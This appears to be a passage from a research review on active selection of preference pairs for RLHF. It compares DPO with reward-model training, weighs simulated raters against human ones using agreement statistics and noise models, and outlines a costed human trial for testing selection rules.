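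Perhaps the most important difference is whether the label trains the policy directly, as in DPO, or trains a reward model. Take two pairs whose true score gaps are 0.2 and 3, so that the better response wins with probability $p = 0.55$ and $p = 0.95$. Early in training, DPO's average push toward the better response is proportional to $p - \tfrac12$, which is nine times as large for the large-gap pair. The Fisher information in the label contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is about five times as large for the small-gap pair. A reward model uses the same logistic loss as DPO, so the difference lies in what happens afterwards. DPO directly changes the probability of the two responses, so a pair of mediocre responses is poor training data. A reward model can learn from the same pair that raters care about accuracy, for example, and apply this to other pairs, including large-gap pairs that are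 well suited to training the policy.

The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. InfoMax's pairs were bad for DPO but slightly better than random ones for a reward model, which is consistent with it. The online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues fits too, because the policy also trains on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. But DeltaUCB chose pairs with a large gap and had the best reward-model score in the main comparison. And in SEA, where the policy learned directly from the labelled pairs, picking the most uncertain pair was the second-best exploration rule.

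Researchers could test the hypothesis cheaply with public models by collecting one set of labels on uncertain pairs and another on random pairs, all from the current policy. They could train a policy by DPO directly on each set. They could also train a reward model on each set, use it to pick the best and worst of sixteen new responses to each prompt, and train a policy by DPO on those pairs instead. If the explanation is right, uncertain pairs should do worse than random pairs when the policy trains on them directly, but better when they are used to train a reward model first.

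## What simulated raters can and cannot show

Most of the experiments that trained a policy used a model in place of human raters, so researchers could afford to give every rule the same number of labels and repeat the runs. Running each of the nine rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* just once, with one human label per prompt, would have cost about $1.4 million at the earlier estimate of $2.58 per label.

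A model can also label responses that appear in no existing dataset. The experiments in *ActiveDPO* (2025) needed labels on newly generated responses in every round, so the researchers trained a reward model on recorded human choices to serve as the rater.

A simulated rater usually applies one fixed scale of quality, and any inconsistency in its choices tends to follow the Bradley–Terry model. It replies instantly and never gets tired. These differences from human raters could make a selection rule look better or worse in simulation than it is in practice.

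### How often raters agree

Melo and colleagues write that labelers typically agree 60 to 75% of the time. The lower figure probably comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), but raters in that study picked the best of four texts, so guessing would produce only 25% agreement. The ratio $(a-c)/(1-c)$ corrects for chance agreement, where $a$ is the rate at which two raters agree and $c$ is the rate expected from guessing. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

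The table includes crowdworkers from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a framework for testing training methods with simulated raters.

| Study | Who made the choices | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two researchers, on summaries | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two hired labelers, on summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
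| Ziegler and colleagues | Two hired labelers, on positive tone | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers who supplied training data | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two other labelers | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| AlpacaFarm | One crowdworker and the majority of three others | 2 | 66% | 0.32 |

The researchers in the 2019 study were thus about as consistent as InstructGPT's labelers, and the people they hired were much less so. (The main text of that paper gives 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and labelers. The table follows the paper's appendix.)

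Models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. AlpacaFarm's simulated raters agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) also reports about 68% agreement between automatic scores and human labels on 5,200 comparisons.

A selection rule, however, depends on *which* comparisons are uncertain, and two raters can have the same overall agreement rate but disagree about different comparisons. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per comparison. The two students, who could also answer "no preference", gave the same answer 59% of the time and picked opposite responses 19% of the time. Language models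 agreed with each other more than the students did. The models' labels correlated moderately with the students' preferences but matched poorly on how much better the preferred response was.

The students also rated every response separately, from 1 to 5. A student's ratings implied the same preference as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. The comparisons on which two students strongly disagreed mostly differed between the two formats, with an overlap of about 25%. Ambiguity therefore depends partly on how researchers ask the question. A filter that removes comparisons a model classifies as ambiguous could easily discard some that people would agree on.

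### Mistakes and split opinions

An agreement rate of 72% can arise in two different ways. Every comparison may have a response that most raters prefer, with each rater picking it 83% of the time. Or raters may all agree on 44% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest. More labels would reveal the preferred response in the first case, but would be useless on the comparisons where raters choose at random.

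The summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues fit the first explanation better. The majority of three labelers matched a researcher's choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeler. If labelers err independently, the majority should match about 78% of the time. If the disagreement came only from coin tosses, the majority would do no better than one labeler. Researchers also agreed about 95% of the time after discussing comparisons, although some may have given in. But OpenAI's screening of labelers would have removed many people with different tastes.

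### How noise affects selection

A rule that picks the closest pairs collects the noisiest labels. Researchers on the summarisation project agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and a human one. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from the same RLHF policy, which is the kind online RLHF mostly collects. If their errors were independent, each researcher picked the better summary 89% of the time on the easy comparisons and 77% on the hard ones. The majority of three labels on a hard comparison would then be right 87% of the time, slightly less often than one label on an easy comparison.

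Noisy labels on close pairs can help estimate small score gaps. The waste comes from mistaking aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty. Suppose raters are evenly split on a comparison, and the learner initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The entropy of its prediction is 1 bit, and it is still 1 bit after 100 labels that split 50–50, so a rule that uses only entropy still gives this comparison the highest possible score. Over the same 100 labels, BALD's estimate of the information in the next label falls from 0.28 bits to 0.007.

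A developer can collect thousands of comparisons without realizing that they repeat one question in different words, such as whether a friendly tone is better than a formal one.

An experiment can reveal this waste only if its simulated rater makes realistic mistakes. The next table gives the chance that a rater picks the worse response under four assumptions. The third comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early RLHF study of video games and simulated robots. They fitted the reward model assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the answer is obvious.

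| Assumption | Score gap 0.2 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater never errs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 45% | 27% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, with 10% random answers | 46% | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| The rater's choice flips 25% of the time | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A rater that never errs, as in SEA's main experiments, gives an advantage to rules that pick pairs with similar rewards, because it labels those pairs as reliably as any others. A Bradley–Terry rater almost never mislabels pairs with a large reward gap, which gives an advantage to rules that select them. The ranking of the rules can therefore depend on the simulated noise, and it did change when Liu and colleagues replaced SEA's rater with GPT-4o-mini.

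AlpacaFarm was an early attempt to make the noise in simulated labels realistic. Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated raters by varying the model, the prompt and the examples, then flipped a quarter of the labels. Simulated training labels cost $6 per thousand, compared with $300 per thousand for labels from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were paid $21 an hour, so they evidently spent less than a minute on each label.

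Over-optimization appeared with human labels and with simulated labels that had added variability. It did not appear with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, even though these matched human choices more often than the noisy simulated labels did. A researcher using the single-prompt labels would have concluded that it is safe to optimize for much longer.

Dubois and colleagues compared how training methods ranked in AlpacaFarm's simulation and in human evaluation, and found a correlation of 0.98. They did not test rules for selecting pairs. AlpacaFarm flips labels equally often on close and lopsided pairs, so its noise reproduces only part of the problem with choosing close pairs. The rest would have to come from differences among the 13 simulated raters.

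### Raters who differ from one another

Suppose half of all raters prefer a short answer to a thorough one 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. The pooled labels split evenly, so a standard reward model learns to score the two answers equally, even though each person's choice is quite predictable. If the developer records who supplied each label, some of the uncertainty that looked aleatoric becomes epistemic, meaning that more data can reduce it, and choosing the rater becomes as important as choosing the comparison.

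Dsouza and Kovatchev describe earlier work on this problem. Wang and Plank choose which annotators to ask as well as which items to label. Poddar and colleagues train reward models that distinguish users with different preferences, and these outperformed existing approaches by 10 to 25%.

The evidence on choosing which pairs to label is weaker. *LEMUR* (2026) trains simulated robots with labels from programmed teachers that have different goals. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates improved performance only modestly over uniform sampling. The amount of behaviour shown in each comparison affected performance more. These teachers follow fixed goals consistently, so the result may not carry over to people.

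A person's standards can also change over time. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human ones in most batches. The share of labelers who preferred each kind of summary stayed roughly constant.

### Trials with people

Claims about active selection with human raters often start from the work of Christiano and colleagues. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and typically chose between them within three to five seconds. The algorithm selected these pairs from a pool of candidates ten times as large, picking those on which three reward models disagreed most.

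The comparison with random selection, however, used labels from a program that knew the true reward. It covered the robot tasks, with 700 labels and five runs each, and the games, mostly with 5,500 labels and three runs each. On some tasks, selection by disagreement made performance worse. The experiments with people had only one run per task, always with the selection rule, so they don't show whether the rule saved any human labels.

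Comparing simulated labels with human ones shows how the two differ. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On the games, they often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace. But for a four-legged robot, human labels worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the researchers had told people to favor clips in which it stood upright.

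If human labels were less informative than simulated ones, that alone wouldn't change the data efficiency gain from active selection. If each human label were half as informative, for example, random selection and active selection would both need twice as many. The gain would change if humans made more mistakes on the comparisons that active selection picks than on randomly chosen ones.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) comes closer to a direct test. Six people each labeled 100 comparisons of paths through a maze. The researchers trained on 15 labels chosen either at random or by ensemble disagreement. Random selection did slightly better when choosing from one person's 100 labels and slightly worse when choosing from all 600. The researchers think selecting by disagreement needs a large pool, which is plausible, but differences this small could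 be due to chance.

No trial with a language model appears to have compared a selection rule with random selection with people supplying labels during training. The studies by Melo and colleagues and by Gleave and Irving used real human choices, but from a fixed pool.

Ziegler and colleagues tested online collection with human labelers. They trained policies with 60,000 labels collected either online or from the starting model. Labelers preferred the online policy's summaries 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. On two simpler tasks, writing cheerful or vivid continuations, online collection with 5,000 labels made no difference.

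These were also single runs. In the same study, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, so random variation may have hidden the benefit of doubling the data. The labelers also preferred the 60,000-label policy's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, although 71% of the policy's sentences were copied from the posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the labelers saved time by checking whether text was copied. Using the same people for training and grading can therefore hide a quirk, as using the same model can.

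### The delay between question and label

A simulated rater answers before the next update, so it doesn't show how a selection rule performs when answers arrive late. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 questions waiting at all times to keep human labelers busy. A selection rule in that system would choose each new question before seeing the answers to at least 1,000 earlier ones, equivalent to about 16 of the 64-label batches in the Google DeepMind experiments.

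Delay also makes quality control harder. By the time the vendor identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues had trouble debugging a system in which labeling and training ran at the same time, and recommended collecting large batches of labels instead. Retraining the model can also cause delays. In the maze study, the researchers collected all the labels first because they couldn't retrain the ensemble quickly enough between questions.

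Researchers could measure how much delayed labels hurt performance without hiring human raters, by withholding each simulated label until the algorithm has chosen another 1,000 comparisons.

### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing human trial would change only how the developer chooses comparisons. Every run would start from the same policy and use the same prompts, batch size and number of training steps. Some runs would use random pairs from the current policy, and others would use the pairs with the most ensemble disagreement. The developer would randomly assign raters from one pool to the runs, without telling them how the comparisons were chosen. Batches of 1,000 would be realistic for a vendor.

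Disagreement may be highest on long or difficult responses, which could be better training data for other reasons. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a control for this in experiments with model judges. Some runs would train on comparisons selected without regard to disagreement, but with the same distribution of reward-model scores as the comparisons selected for it. If these runs do equally well, disagreement doesn't explain why the selected comparisons are useful. The human trial should match the comparisons on length as well as score.

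People who supplied no training labels should grade the policies. The researchers should also run general benchmarks to catch the kind of collapse that win rates failed to show in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. The trial should record how long each label takes, because if the chosen comparisons take 50% longer to judge, a 1.5-fold gain in data efficiency saves no money on raters paid by the hour.

The number of runs depends on the size of the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ points in win rate at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

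$$k = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose $s$ is 2.5 points, similar to many results in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, and doubling the labels adds 3 points to the win rate. The table gives the cost of comparing two methods at 10,000 labels per run, with at least three runs each.

| True data efficiency gain | Difference in win rate | Runs per method | Total labels | Cost at $2.58 per label |
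|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.8 points | 32 | 640,000 | $1.65 million |
| 2 | 3 points | 11 | 220,000 | $568,000 |
| 10 | 10 points | 3 | 60,000 | $155,000 |

With short responses and AlpacaFarm's rate of 30 cents per label, testing for a twofold gain would cost about $66,000. The matched control would add another 50%, and grading would cost extra.

A large gain would thus be fairly cheap to detect, but measuring it would cost more. Confirming that 10,000 chosen labels are as useful as 100,000 random ones would require continuing at least one run with random selection to 100,000 labels, which would cost $258,000.
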